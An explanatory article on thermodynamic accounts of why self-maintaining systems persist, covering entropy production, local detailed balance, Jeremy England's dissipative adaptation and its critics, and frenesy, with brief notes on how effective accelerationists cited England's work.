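# Thermodynamic explanations of why self-maintaining systems persist, and their use in arguments for AI succession

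## How order can last while energy flows through it

Thermodynamics is the physics of heat, work and the direction in which processes run. Thermodynamic explanations of persistence apply it to self-maintaining systems, such as flames, storms and living cells, which keep their form only while energy flows through them. These systems use the flow to rebuild or preserve their own organisation. Without fuel a flame goes out almost at once, while an animal can live for weeks without food before it dies.

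Researchers disagree about how far thermodynamics explains why self-maintaining systems persist. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter under a continuing supply of energy tends towards states reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of work, a hypothesis he called dissipative adaptation. Others emphasise how fast changes happen, or copying and natural selection. The dispute spread beyond physics in 2022, when the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that wants to speed up AI and other technology, built on England's work to claim that physics favours advanced AI as humanity's successor. A pan of oil on a stove can show most of the basic physics needed to judge these ideas.

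### The heated pan

When a burner gently warms a flat pan of oil with a cool lid resting on the liquid, heat passes up from molecule to molecule by conduction, while the oil as a whole stays still. With enough heat, the oil starts to move. Hot oil rises, cools under the lid and sinks again, and the layer divides into a regular pattern of rolls or hexagonal columns. Henri Bénard first studied the effect in 1900. In *On Principles of Emergent Organization*, a review of attempts to explain such patterns, Rupe and Crutchfield (2023) note that in water the columns are about a million times larger than the molecular scale.

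The pattern appears when the push from outside outweighs the processes that smooth differences away. For a fluid layer, physicists measure the contest with the Rayleigh number:

Ra = g β ΔT h³ / (ν α)

Here g is gravity, β is how much the fluid expands when warmed, ΔT is the temperature difference between bottom and top, and h is the depth. The denominator contains the viscosity ν and the rate α at which heat diffuses. In a layer closed by plates above and below, convection starts when the Rayleigh number reaches about 1,708. Because the depth is cubed, a layer twice as deep needs only an eighth of the temperature difference.

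The burner is the drive, an outside source that keeps supplying usable energy. The kitchen air is a heat bath, large enough to absorb heat from the pan without getting noticeably warmer. Once the rolls have formed, the oil is in a steady state, in which the average temperature and speed at each point stay constant while heat keeps passing through. If the burner is turned off, the rolls slow down and die out until the oil, pan and room reach equilibrium, where they share one temperature and nothing flows. The two states are easy to confuse because both look constant. The physicist Maes (2025), in *What is Nonequilibrium?*, compares equilibrium to a still lake and a driven steady state to a flowing river.

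### Why the rolls do not break the second law

Rudolf Clausius stated the second law of thermodynamics in the 1850s as the principle that heat does not flow by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. Lord Kelvin's version was that no engine can turn heat into work with no other effect. In 1865 Clausius introduced entropy to express the law in numbers. A heat bath at temperature T gains entropy Q/T when it takes in heat Q, and loses the same amount when it gives off Q. Ludwig Boltzmann later explained entropy as Boltzmann's constant, k_B, times the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that would all look the same from outside. In these terms, the second law is that the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from fluctuations far too small to notice in everyday objects.

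Suppose 100 joules a second pass through the oil from a base held at 373 kelvin (100 °C) to a lid held at 293 kelvin (20 °C). Each second, the base loses 0.268 joules per kelvin of entropy and the lid gains 0.341. The difference, 0.073 joules per kelvin, is new entropy, about 5 × 10²¹ in units of k_B. This total increase across the system and its surroundings is called dissipation, or entropy production. While the rolls turn steadily, the oil's own entropy stays constant, so all the new entropy ends up in the surroundings.

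The second law allows local order because a system's entropy can fall as long as its surroundings gain at least as much entropy as the system loses. Rupe and Crutchfield split any change in a system's entropy into a part that irreversible processes create inside it, which is never negative, and a part that it exchanges with its surroundings, which can have either sign. The system's entropy falls when it exports more than it creates. *Self-oscillation* (2011) compares convection to a heat engine because the liquid takes in energy at lower entropy and returns it at higher entropy, and the flow of heat keeps the liquid circulating.

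Popular accounts also tend to call entropy "disorder", which is misleading. Long thin rods with room to slide often line up because they gain more freedom to move about than they lose by pointing the same way, so the tidier arrangement has the higher entropy. This confusion has hindered research. In the early 1950s, Boris Belousov discovered a chemical mixture that changes colour back and forth, but he could not get it published. Rupe and Crutchfield blame the belief that such apparent unmixing would violate the second law. It did not, because the mixture was out of equilibrium the whole time and used up its ingredients as it oscillated.

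It used up free energy, the part of a system's energy that can still do work at a given temperature. For a system of fixed volume in contact with a heat bath at temperature T, free energy is F = E − TS, where E is the system's energy and S its entropy. When such a system changes without doing any work, the fall in F divided by T equals the total entropy created in the system and bath, so minimizing free energy is the same as maximizing total entropy. Free energy also determines probabilities at equilibrium, where a condition whose free energy is higher by ΔF is less likely by a factor of e^(ΔF/k_BT), and k_BT is the typical energy of thermal motion. *Minimum entropy production principle from a dynamical fluctuation law* traces the success of these minimum and maximum rules to that link with probability. An organism can starve in warm air despite the thermal energy around it, because heat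 at a single temperature cannot do work. It needs free energy from food or sunlight.

### Local detailed balance

The second law gives a direction for large systems. For single molecular steps, where chance matters, there is a sharper rule, and several of the arguments about persistence start from it. Local detailed balance links how much likelier a step is than its reverse to the entropy the step produces:

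P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(entropy produced, in units of k_B)

The top line is the chance that a system in the first state moves to the second within some short time. The bottom line is the chance that a system in the second state moves back. If the two states are otherwise alike, the entropy produced is the heat released to the bath divided by k_BT. A step that releases 20 k_BT is then e²⁰, or about 490 million, times as likely as its reverse. A step that releases 1 k_BT is only 2.7 times as likely as its reverse, so molecules often take such steps backwards. A cell gets roughly 20 k_BT of free energy from splitting one molecule of ATP, its common chemical fuel.

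The rule follows from counting and from the fact that the laws of mechanics work equally well in reverse. *Local detailed balance* (Maes, 2020) gives the general derivation, but a small example shows the idea. Suppose the starting condition, system and bath together, covers 10 microscopic arrangements, the end condition covers 1,000, and the motion takes 5 of the 10 to the end condition. Reversing every velocity at the end sends those same 5 back to where they started. The chance of going forward is therefore 5 in 10, and the chance of going back is 5 in 1,000. The ratio of these chances is 100, the same as the ratio of 1,000 to 10. It equals e raised to the difference between the natural logarithms of 1,000 and 10, and that difference is the entropy produced.

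The example also shows why the words "otherwise alike" matter. If the final state of the system has only a tenth as many internal arrangements as the first, the system has lost entropy, and the ratio drops from 490 million to 49 million. Work also affects the ratio. *Stochastic thermodynamics of single enzymes and molecular motors* (2010) includes a term for the applied force in the same formula for a motor protein, a molecule that burns fuel to pull loads inside a cell. If the fuel supplies 20 k_BT per step and the load takes up 8 k_BT of it as work, the exponent falls to 12 and the forward step is about 163,000 times likelier than the backward one. If the load takes up all 20, the two steps are equally likely and the motor stalls.

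The rule holds only when the surroundings consist of baths that are each at equilibrium and separate from one another, and when the system's contact with them is weak. *Estimating Entropy Production Rates with First-Passage Processes* (2022) adds that the surroundings must relax quickly. Maes illustrates what can go wrong, using a site that holds at most one particle and switches between two reservoirs of particles. Faster switching produces more entropy. Yet in the limit of infinitely fast switching, the averaged rates look exactly like those of a system at equilibrium, so anyone calculating the dissipation from them would get zero. The rule is also hard to apply to living tissue, because the surroundings of a particle inside a cell include working motors and are far from equilibrium.

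Even where all the conditions hold, local detailed balance fixes only the ratio between the rates of a step and its reverse, not how fast either happens. Maes writes each rate as a driving factor, which depends on the entropy produced, multiplied by an activity factor, which is the same in both directions and so cancels from the ratio. The activity factor is kinetic and includes the effect of barriers to the step, and no comparable principle determines it. Two steps may each release 20 k_BT, yet one may happen a thousand times a second and the other once in a million years. The rule therefore does not determine which of two different steps away from the same state is faster, and Maes calls it at most "only half of the story".

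### What it means to persist

Arguments about persistence often shift between different meanings of the word. A boulder persists without a supply of energy because its atoms hardly ever rearrange, since the energy barriers to doing so are many times higher than k_BT. Matter can persist this way even when it has free energy to lose. A diamond at everyday pressure would release heat by turning into graphite, but the barrier is high enough that it does not do so over geological ages.

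A flame persists differently. Its shape stays the same while fresh gas replaces the old many times a second, and the rolls in the pan likewise keep their places while the oil passes through them. Both dissipate energy for as long as they last, and both disappear when the energy that drives them is cut off. Maes notes in his lectures, as a basic observation, that a steady current cannot exist without releasing some heat, at least in ordinary classical systems (superconductors carry currents that continue with no drive and no loss).

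A lineage of bacteria outlasts every bacterium in it because each parent passes its pattern to its copies. The lineage continues as long as copies appear at least as fast as they are lost. Making each copy uses free energy, but this way of persisting doesn't require a lot of it, and a lineage that uses little may well outlast one that wastes energy.

One organism can persist in all of these ways. A growing bacterium keeps its chemistry steady by burning food, and it belongs to a lineage. When food runs out, some species form spores, which shut down nearly all their chemistry and can last for years, much as a grain of sand does. A spore dissipates almost no energy and survives conditions that would kill the growing cell. We can therefore infer little about boulders or spores from a finding that dissipation accompanies persistence in flames, and we would need a separate argument to apply it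 to lineages.

### From Schrödinger to Prigogine

Erwin Schrödinger, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, brought the question of how organisms hold off decay to a wide public in *What Is Life?* (1944), a short book based on lectures he gave in Dublin. He answered that an organism feeds on "negative entropy", by which he meant that it takes in highly ordered matter and gives it back degraded. After physicists objected to the phrase, he added a note saying that for an audience of physicists he would have spoken of free energy. He explained heredity differently, arguing that genes last because they are molecules held together as firmly as a solid, which is closer to how the boulder persists than to how the flame does. Schrödinger explained how an organism can keep going without breaking the second law, but not why matter should form organisms in the first place.

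The chemist Ilya Prigogine, who won the Nobel Prize in 1977, tried to build a general theory. He coined the term "dissipative structures" for patterns, such as convection cells, that exist only while energy or matter flows through them. His best-known result, from the 1940s, is the principle of minimum entropy production. *Nonlinear Closure Relations Theory for Transport Processes in Non-Equilibrium Systems* (2009) states that as a system near equilibrium relaxes, its rate of entropy production falls until it reaches the steady state. Near equilibrium, then, a system settles into the state of least dissipation rather than using up free energy as fast as possible.

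Prigogine's principle of minimum entropy production is only an approximation, and it works best near equilibrium. In a metal rod of constant conductivity with its ends held at 373 and 293 kelvin, the actual temperature falls in a straight line, so the middle is at 333 kelvin. Rupe and Crutchfield repeat a calculation of the profile that would minimize entropy production, which is a curve with the middle at about 330.6 kelvin. They conclude that the principle is strictly true only at equilibrium itself. That is correct, but it understates how well the principle works close to equilibrium. When the ends are one degree apart, the two profiles differ by less than a thousandth of a degree, and Maes still lists the principle as valid in that range.

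Prigogine and Paul Glansdorff hoped to find an entropy-based quantity whose behaviour would show which states are stable at any distance from equilibrium. Rupe and Crutchfield call the result a failed theory because the proposed quantity does not, in general, determine stability. They add that the ordinary equations for fluid motion and heat flow explain the onset of convection without invoking entropy production. Their verdict leaves "dissipative structure" usable as a description of convection rolls and flames, but it removes the hope of predicting from entropy alone which structures will form.

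No principle of minimum or maximum entropy production has won general acceptance for systems far from equilibrium, which include every living thing. The maximum principle holds that systems settle where entropy production is highest. *On the validity of entropy production principles for linear electrical circuits* finds no fundamental difference in nature or validity between it and the minimum principle, and concludes that both hold only near equilibrium. The claim that physics selects structures for how much they dissipate therefore needs another basis. England's argument starts from the reversibility of microscopic motion, which also underlies local detailed balance.

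## England's case that driven matter favours states with a history of dissipation

Local detailed balance compares a single microscopic step with its reverse. England wanted to explain, on a larger scale, which of its many possible arrangements a body of matter is likely to reach after a drive has acted on it for some time. He gave the idea its best-known form in 2015, while at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His argument combines an exact formula, which follows from established physics, with a conjecture about what the formula implies for large collections of particles. Most of the dispute concerns the conjecture.

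### From single steps to whole histories

The physicist Gavin Crooks supplied the starting point in 1999, with a relation between a whole path and its reverse. A path is a complete record of how the system moves from start to finish, like a film of every particle. Crooks compared the chance of seeing the film with the chance of seeing it run backwards when the drive also runs backwards:

P(path) / P*(reversed path) = e^(Q/k_BT)

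Here Q is the heat that the system releases into its surroundings along the path, and the star marks the reversed drive. Each probability is conditional on the system starting in the first state of the path it describes. Crooks's relation holds however strong the drive is and however it varies over time, so it also covers systems far from equilibrium, where Prigogine's methods failed.

Work enters through the conservation of energy. Suppose the drive does work W on the system while the system's own energy changes from E_i to E_j. Whatever the system does not store leaves as heat, so Q = W − (E_j − E_i). Putting this into Crooks's relation, and adding up all the paths that lead from i to j in a given time, gives the total chance of reaching j:

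P(i→j) = e^(−(E_j − E_i)/k_BT) × P*(j→i) / ⟨e^(−W/k_BT)⟩_j

The angle brackets mean an average over the paths from i to j, weighted by how often each path occurs. Because the average is of the exponential of the work, not the work itself, a few unusual paths can dominate the result.

England compared two possible outcomes, j and k, from the same start. Dividing the expression for j by the one for k removes the starting energy and leaves three factors:

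P(i→j) / P(i→k) = e^(−(E_j − E_k)/k_BT) × [P*(j→i) / P*(k→i)] × [⟨e^(−W/k_BT)⟩_k / ⟨e^(−W/k_BT)⟩_j]

The first factor favours the outcome with lower energy, as at equilibrium. The second compares how readily the system returns to its starting point from j and from k. It reflects kinetics, because a low barrier speeds up travel in both directions, so a state that is easy to return from is usually easy to reach. The third factor favours j if the paths to j absorb more work than the paths to k. With no drive and unlimited time, the last two factors equal 1 and only the energy difference matters.

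Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, wrote the same result in different notation, for large-scale conditions that each cover many microscopic arrangements. Their version has an extra factor that favours the outcome with more arrangements, and it uses heat in place of work, so the energy difference needs no separate term. They describe the expression as a generalised free energy for driven systems. The journal version, published under the same title in 2016, keeps that description and adds a second example, a population with two types of growing replicator.

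### Putting numbers into the formula

If j and k have the same energy and the system is equally likely to return from each, the first two factors are 1. If every path to j also absorbs 5 k_BT more work than every path to k, the third factor is e⁵, and j is about 148 times as likely as k. This large preference requires little extra work, about a quarter of the energy a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP.

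If the return from j is instead 1,000 times less likely than the return from k, perhaps because a high barrier stands in front of j, the preference falls from 148 to about 0.15. State k is then nearly seven times as likely as j. The extra work is unchanged, but the kinetic factor outweighs it.

The exponential average can also limit the effect of work. Suppose that 1% of the paths to j absorb no work and that none of the paths to k do either. Each path to j that absorbs no work contributes e⁰, or 1, to the average for j, so that average cannot fall below 0.01 and the third factor cannot exceed 100. If the other 99% of paths to j absorb 10 k_BT each, the factor is just under 100. It would be about 22,000 if all the paths to j absorbed that much. The 1% have such a large effect because they are easy to retrace in reverse, and in this example they account for more than 99% of the returns from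 j.

The factors also depend on one another. A system could reach j and k equally often, 10% of the time each, even if it absorbed 5 k_BT on the way to j and nothing on the way to k. The formula would still hold, because a return from j would be 148 times less likely than a return from k (about 0.07% against 10%), and the two effects would cancel. Absorbing more work on the way to j therefore doesn't by itself make j the more likely outcome. England's argument also requires the outcomes being compared to have similar return probabilities.

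Perunov and colleagues recognised that anyone who already knew the return probabilities for a complicated system would know enough about its motion to simulate it and get the answer that way. The formula is useful for prediction only if one can say something about the work without that knowledge.

### How a drive can push in one direction

In the same 2014 version, they built a small model in which the return probabilities are equal by design. A particle sits in the middle of three sites in a row. All three sites have the same energy, and a barrier of height ΔE stands on each side of the particle, so it is equally likely to hop left or right. The drive then raises and lowers the energy of the left-hand site, together with the barrier between it and the middle site, by up to half of ΔE.

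Because the left barrier and the energy of the left-hand site rise and fall together, a particle on the left always faces a barrier of ΔE on its way back, as a particle on the right does. On the way out, however, the left barrier drops to half its normal height once per cycle, and most leftward hops happen around that moment. The left-hand site is then also at its lowest energy, so the particle gives up ΔE/2 as heat when it lands. If ΔE is 10 k_BT, a leftward hop when the barrier is lowest is 148 times as likely as a rightward one. Over a whole cycle the ratio is about 27, because hops at other moments release less heat.

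This model shows the mechanism England had in mind. A drive helps the system over a barrier that it would rarely cross through thermal motion alone. If the energy then escapes into the surroundings, the system can't use it to cross back. Some random changes of shape are therefore harder to undo than others, and the hardest to undo tend to occur while the system is absorbing and dissipating a lot of work. As these changes build up, the system increasingly resembles the shapes it had when it dissipated most.

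Part of England's case is a theorem about changes between two large-scale conditions. The average total entropy a change produces, in units of k_B, must be at least the natural logarithm of how much likelier the change is than its reverse. If the two conditions have equal free energy, a change a million times likelier than its reverse dissipates at least 13.8 k_BT on average. England pointed out that the same rule limits how long a structure can last. A structure might form in about a second, dissipate 20 k_BT in forming, and have the same free energy as its unassembled parts. If the drive looks the same forwards and backwards in time, that structure can last no more than about 15 years on average before it disassembles by the reverse route. England had used this rule in 2013 to derive a minimum for the heat that a replicator releases.

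The theorem gives the minimum dissipation required for a change to be hard to reverse. It does not imply that matter will dissipate that much, or determine whether a structure that has dissipated 20 k_BT lasts 15 years or a minute.

### The conjecture about large collections of particles

England's further step relies on the large number of ways that many particles can be arranged. He supposed that very many of these arrangements would have equal energies and be equally accessible from a given start, but would differ greatly in how well they absorb work from the drive. Only the third factor would vary among them, so the likely outcomes would be those with a history of absorbing a lot of work. England called this speculative and said it needed testing in particular systems.

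Different arrangements of particles are likely to absorb very different amounts of energy. A child on a swing goes much higher when the pushes match the swing's rhythm, and a collection of bonded particles likewise responds strongly at its natural frequencies. These frequencies depend on which particles are bonded to which, so light or vibration of one frequency may do much work on one arrangement and almost none on another. An arrangement that forms while the particles are resonating with the drive may therefore look designed for that drive, which is why England named the process dissipative adaptation.

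The assumption of equal access is harder to defend. With so many arrangements, some pairs are likely to have equal return probabilities, but those pairs may not include the outcomes that usually occur. If return probabilities vary by factors of a billion across the whole set, the most accessible arrangements may be the most common outcomes regardless of how much work they absorb. Perunov and colleagues accept that the final outcome depends on the balance between access, disorder and dissipation. They argue only that dissipation can decide the outcome when the drive is strong and reliable enough.

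Perunov and colleagues make reliability exact by writing the third factor as the average heat released on the way to an outcome minus a penalty for how much that heat varies from one path to the next. When the heat follows a bell curve, the penalty is half the square of its standard deviation, with heat measured in units of k_BT. An outcome that releases 10 k_BT on average with a standard deviation of 4 scores 10 − 8 = 2. An outcome that releases 5 k_BT on average with a standard deviation of 1 scores 4.5, so it is about 12 times as likely if the other factors are equal. Perunov and colleagues say that the path with the highest average dissipation need not be the likely one, which distinguishes their proposal from the maximum entropy production principle.

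Perunov and colleagues use a second hopping model to show why variation in heat counts against an outcome. In this model, two routes connect the same pair of sites, and the drive opens them at opposite points of its cycle. A particle releases heat on one route and absorbs the same amount on the other, so the average is zero. They vary a single energy that sets both the height of the barriers and the strength of the drive. As this energy grows, the heat varies more from one crossing to the next and crossings become much rarer, although the average heat and the chance of a return stay practically the same. They attribute the effect to the two routes, because the drive can sometimes help a particle return by a different route from the one it came by. Much of the heat in a driven system can come from such round trips, which leave no lasting change.

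None of this involves copying. In biology, adaptation usually means that organisms with useful traits left more offspring. Perunov and colleagues suggest that dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes might owe their form to their history of dissipation, even though such structures "did not have parents". In *Reconsidering Life's Origin*, a short popular article, England says he thinks it is somewhat dangerous to get into the habit of using natural selection to explain everything an organism does well.

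Perunov and colleagues give replicators a special place. To keep dissipating reliably, a structure has to use the work it absorbs to change shape, and the change may spoil whatever made it good at absorbing work. Copying avoids this problem because it changes the system as a whole while preserving the successful pattern. Their argument does not establish their further claim that, for a system made of replicators, the Darwinian and thermodynamic accounts become the same. Each act of copying requires some minimum dissipation, but it does not follow that the replicator that dissipates most will outcompete the others.

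### Resonance in a simulated chemistry

Kachman, Owen and England (2017), in *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space*, tested the conjecture in a simulation simple enough to measure every quantity in the argument. They confined 20 particles to a line and let any two form or break a bond that acted like a spring. The particles could bond in roughly 10³⁹ ways, each with its own natural frequencies. A rhythmic force pushed on one particle, going through many cycles between changes in bonding.

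Without the drive, the particles formed random networks whose natural frequencies clustered in a broad hump. Driving them added a peak to this hump at the drive's frequency. When Kachman and colleagues changed the frequency, the peak moved with it, as long as the new frequency lay within the hump. The driven networks also absorbed more work than random ones at every frequency tested, and their dissipation rose steadily before levelling off.

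The peak had to come from the particular pattern of bonds rather than their number. The drive had reduced the number of bonds, and a network with fewer springs vibrates differently, but undriven networks with the same average number of bonds showed no peak. The driven networks also passed more of the force to the vibrations that could respond to it most strongly.

The simulation also supports the proposed mechanism. Kachman and colleagues sorted the networks by how fast they dissipated energy and found that changes that raised the rate were harder to reverse than changes that lowered it. The changes that raised the rate also took in more extra work while the particles settled into their new motion. These results closely match the hypothesis and are much better evidence for it than a rise in dissipation alone would have been.

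However, the result depended on an unusual kind of bond, the "catch bond", which becomes harder to break as it stretches. Resonant networks stretch their bonds more, so catch bonds hold them together longer. Catch bonds exist in nature, but ordinary chemical bonds tend to break more easily under strain. When Kachman and colleagues reran the simulation with bonds of the ordinary kind, the drive removed the resonant networks, and the particles ended up absorbing less work than an undriven group would have.

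They describe the survivors as the "shattered" remains of structures that had resonated, absorbed work and broken up irreversibly. They still count this as dissipative adaptation because the frequencies missing from the remains are a mark of the drive. Their reading is consistent with the formula, which concerns the work absorbed on the way to an outcome. It also makes the hypothesis, as they use it, compatible with either a rise or a fall in energy use. The direction of the change came from how bonds respond to stretching, and nobody could have worked it out from the formula alone.

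### Chemical networks in a difficult environment

The other simulation from 2017 modelled chemical reactions rather than vibrating particles. In *Spontaneous fine-tuning to environment in many-species chemical reaction networks*, Horowitz and England (2017) connected chemicals at random and supplied an outside energy source that could drive the reactions strongly only at rare combinations of concentrations. They tested whether a mixture would reach these combinations without copying or selection.

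Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) describes mixtures of 25 chemicals with random starting concentrations, reaction rates and rules for which reactions received a push. As the concentrations changed, the strength of the push could change abruptly. The mixtures often settled at equilibrium, where each reaction runs equally fast in both directions. Yet they reached states of extreme forcing, in the top 1% of all possible outcomes for the strength of the push, four times more often than expected.

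This bias is real, but it does not make extreme states the usual result. If their expected frequency were 1 in 100, for example, four times that would still be only 4 in 100. England told Quanta that a mixture is not guaranteed to acquire such a structure. Michael Lässig, a University of Cologne physicist who was not involved in the work, called it a case study of one set of rules in a fairly small system, though he was struck by how quickly the mixtures reached the extreme states.

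The simulation is more informative about apparent design. A biologist who saw only the final mixture might suppose that natural selection had matched its concentrations to an energy source that is hard to use. Chemistry World's *Does adaptation lead to a molecular Darwinism?* sensibly concludes that we should not be too quick to infer a function from apparent fine-tuning. The article adds that Darwinian evolution will take over once inheritance and mutation are present.

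### The laboratory cases

England's 2015 argument also drew on experiments that other groups had run for their own purposes. In the clearest one, Dilip Kondepudi, Bruce Kay and James Dixon placed 40 metal beads in oil under a high-voltage electrode and measured the dissipation as the beads moved. The beads started in random positions and gathered into branching trees that carried current more easily, and the rate of dissipation generally rose.

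The rise depends partly on how the apparatus supplies power. At a fixed voltage, lower resistance increases the current and produces more heat, whereas at a fixed current it would reduce the heat. The experiment shows that a driven system can organise itself into a form that dissipates more, but the result does not necessarily hold for systems with a different kind of supply.

At a much smaller scale, Syoji Ito and colleagues let silver nanoparticles assemble in laser light. (The 2014 paper by Perunov and colleagues calls them nanorods.) The particles formed clumps 50 to 100 nanometres across, whose shapes and orientations depended on the frequency and polarisation of the light. The wavelength at which the clumps responded most strongly was closer to the laser's 1,064 nanometres than it was for single particles. England regarded this as tentative support. The dependence of shape on the light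 is stronger evidence than the shift in wavelength, because silver particles tend to respond at longer wavelengths whenever they clump closely together.

Jacqui Carnall and colleagues used shaking as the energy source in an experiment. They made small ring-shaped molecules that stack into fibres, which grow at their ends. Shaking breaks the fibres, which creates new ends and speeds up growth. Fibres made from rings of seven units normally grow faster than those made from rings of six. Shaking allowed the rings of six to compete, and England suggested that this was because their fibres absorbed the work of shaking and snapped more readily. But the fibres replicate, so ordinary selection explains the outcome equally well, because the type that breaks more often under shaking multiplies faster.

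England's remaining example was more speculative. Volker Schaller and colleagues spread actin filaments, one of the protein fibres that give cells their shape, over a surface covered with molecular motors. The filaments lined up and moved in swirling groups. England suspected that moving together reduced the load on each motor, letting the motors burn ATP faster, but he gave no measurement of that rate.

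None of these experiments compared the quantity in the formula, the work absorbed on the way to each possible outcome. The bead experiment came closest by tracking dissipation over time. The nanoparticle experiment showed that the structure matched the drive but did not measure how the match arose. The experiments make dissipative adaptation plausible in some materials, but the resonance simulation is still stronger evidence for the mechanism because its rules were known and its energy was fully accounted for.

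### A quantum version

In *Dissipative adaptation in a driven spin-boson model within the path-integral formalism*, Goettems, Afonso and colleagues (2026) asked whether the link between work and outcome holds in quantum mechanics. Their model is a particle that can tunnel through a barrier between two resting places. Vibrations in the surrounding material act as the heat bath, and a drive varies the energy difference between the two places. The same model describes superconducting quantum bits, which are commonly used in quantum computers.

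Goettems and colleagues derived an exact expression for the chance that a particle starting on the left will be found on the right at a later time. Like England's formula, the expression has work in an exponential, but it includes only the part of the work associated with the particle being spread across both places at once. The exponent is also imaginary (multiplied by the square root of −1).

The second difference, the imaginary exponent, changes what the expression means. In the classical formula, e^(−W/k_BT) shrinks as W grows, so absorbing more work on the way to an outcome raises that outcome's share if the other factors stay fixed. With an imaginary exponent, the exponential stays the same size and turns like the hand of a clock. More work turns it further, which changes how the particle's possible histories reinforce or cancel one another, and the chance of ending on the right may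 go up or down. Goettems and colleagues present their result as a generalisation of dissipative adaptation. It shows that work and outcome are linked, but not that the particle tends to end up where it has absorbed more work.

The four authors note that under strong driving the particle may settle on the side with higher energy without clearly absorbing more from the drive, and they leave a numerical test of the connection as an open problem. An earlier quantum model by Daniel Valente, one of the four, and his collaborators came closer to England's hypothesis. In that model, a single pulse of light moves a system at zero temperature between two low-energy states by way of a higher one, and the chance of the move is directly proportional to the average work absorbed. The two models suggest that the relation between work and outcome varies from one quantum system to another.

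### The theory of life and England's own limits

The public heard a much larger claim from Quanta Magazine, which introduced the 2017 simulations with "Take chemistry, add energy, get life" and reported that England's earlier work had presented the origin of life as an inevitable result of thermodynamics. England had encouraged this reading in 2014, when he told the magazine that life should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill and that making copies of yourself is a great way to dissipate more energy.

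By 2017 England was more guarded. He told Quanta that he was not claiming to know where life as we know it came from, and that biologists would learn little about living systems from his results in the short term. He suggested that early forms of life may have got some of their useful structure "for free" from physics and then improved it through Darwinian evolution. This is a much weaker claim than that life is inevitable, and it fits the simulations much better.

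Other scientists quoted in the article disagreed about how much even the weaker claim explains. Sara Walker of Arizona State University, who studies life's origins, praised England's use of the new physics but thought it left out how organisms process information. She pointed to Jupiter's Great Red Spot, a storm that has dissipated energy for at least 300 years without becoming anything like a living thing. Eugene Shakhnovich, the Harvard chemist who had supervised England as an undergraduate, considered the work a set of potentially interesting exercises with abstract systems but dismissed any link to biology as "pure and shameless speculations". Neither simulation contains anything that copies itself or inherits a trait, so they do not refute Shakhnovich.

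England had set out the main limits of the physics in 2015. One was that rare paths, such as the idle 1% in the example above, can control the exponential average, so an experimenter may need to know about events too unlikely ever to observe. To make the calculation practical, Perunov and colleagues proposed averaging only over the paths that carry most of the probability. The return probabilities must then count only reversals of those same paths. In the example, the work factor rises from just under 100 to about 22,000, but the matching return probability falls by a similar factor, so the prediction is no stronger.

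England's other main caveat was that a history of dissipation gives no assurance of dissipation in the future. A singer's note can make a glass resonate until it breaks, and the pieces then hardly respond to the note. The most likely result of a strong drive, he wrote, is sometimes a pile of broken shards. He concluded more generally that we cannot assume dissipation rates always increase with time. This matters for e/acc because its founders took his work as support for a future of ever greater energy use.

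Close to equilibrium, England's account is also compatible with entropy production falling over time. In this regime, it requires only that the system produce extra entropy while it relaxes towards its steady state. Once there, the system can produce entropy at the minimum rate that Prigogine described.

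## The case that rates decide which states last

England's conjecture compares outcomes that are about equally easy to reach. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, start instead from cases where some changes happen much faster than others. They argue that these differences in speed can affect which states a system favours only if the system dissipates energy, but that the amount it dissipates does not determine which states those are.

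### Two channels that produce the same entropy

Suppose a molecule switches between two shapes, state 1 and state 2, which have the same energy and the same number of internal arrangements. Two channels connect the states, and a drive pushes the molecule round the loop that the channels form. Going from 1 to 2 through channel A produces 4 units of entropy, and going from 2 to 1 through channel B also produces 4. Baiesi and Maes write the rate of any such step as

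k = ψ e^(s/2)

Here s is the entropy the step produces in the surroundings, in units of k_B, and it changes sign for the reverse step. The activity parameter, ψ, is the kinetic factor that local detailed balance does not determine, and it is the same in both directions.

If ψ is 10 per second for channel A and 1 per second for channel B, the rates per second are:

| | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
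| Channel A | 73.9 | 1.35 |
| Channel B | 0.14 | 7.39 |
| Total | 74.0 | 8.74 |

In a steady state, the molecule goes from 1 to 2 as often as it comes back. It leaves state 1 about 8.5 times as readily as it leaves state 2, so it spends about 8.5 times as long in state 2 as in state 1. If the channels swap speeds, it spends about 8.5 times as long in state 1 instead. In both versions the molecule makes a net 6.6 circuits a second and each circuit produces 8 units of entropy, so the total dissipation is about 53 units a second. Someone who knew only the entropy of each step and the total dissipation could not tell which state the molecule occupies more.

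If channel A is r times as fast as channel B, and each produces s units of entropy, the time in state 2 divided by the time in state 1 is

(r e^s + 1) / (r + e^s)

The ratio is 1 if there is no drive (s = 0), however much faster channel A is, or if the channels are equally fast (r = 1), however much entropy they produce. When A is ten times as fast as B, raising s from 1 to 4 raises the ratio from 2.2 to 8.5, but the ratio cannot exceed 10 however strong the drive is.

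The speeds and the direction of the drive jointly decide which state is favoured. Reversing the drive swaps the favoured state, again with a total dissipation of 53, so it is slightly too simple to say that dissipation only permits selection and that speed alone makes the choice.

### Frenesy

Physicists call the part of the story that entropy leaves out frenesy. Maes (2026), in *Entropy and Frenesy*, an essay from August, describes it as a measure of how much is happening in a system, regardless of direction. The exact definition starts from the probability of a whole path. One part of its logarithm changes sign when the film of the path runs backwards, and the rest stays the same:

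P(path) ∝ e^(Σ/2 − D)

Σ is the entropy that the path sends into the surroundings, in units of k_B, and it changes sign when the path is reversed. D, the frenesy, keeps the same value under reversal and depends on how many jumps the system makes, how long it waits between them and how open the channels are.

For example, a particle in a row of cells might jump right 8 times a second on average and left twice. Suppose a one-second film shows four jumps to the right and two to the left. The reversed film is 16 times less likely because of entropy. Doubling both rates doesn't change this factor, because the entropy per jump stays the same. But the change in frenesy makes the original film about 344 times less likely than before, since a particle that averages 20 jumps a second rarely makes only six.

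Near equilibrium, the response of a current to a small push depends on entropy alone, so frenesy is easy to overlook. Farther from equilibrium, frenesy can reverse the response, so that a harder push reduces the current. Baiesi and Maes describe a particle whose activity parameter falls as the push on it grows, as can happen when obstacles get in its way. They measure the push by the entropy produced per forward jump. In their formula, raising it from 2 to 10 increases the dissipation by about 16% but cuts the current to less than a quarter of its earlier value.

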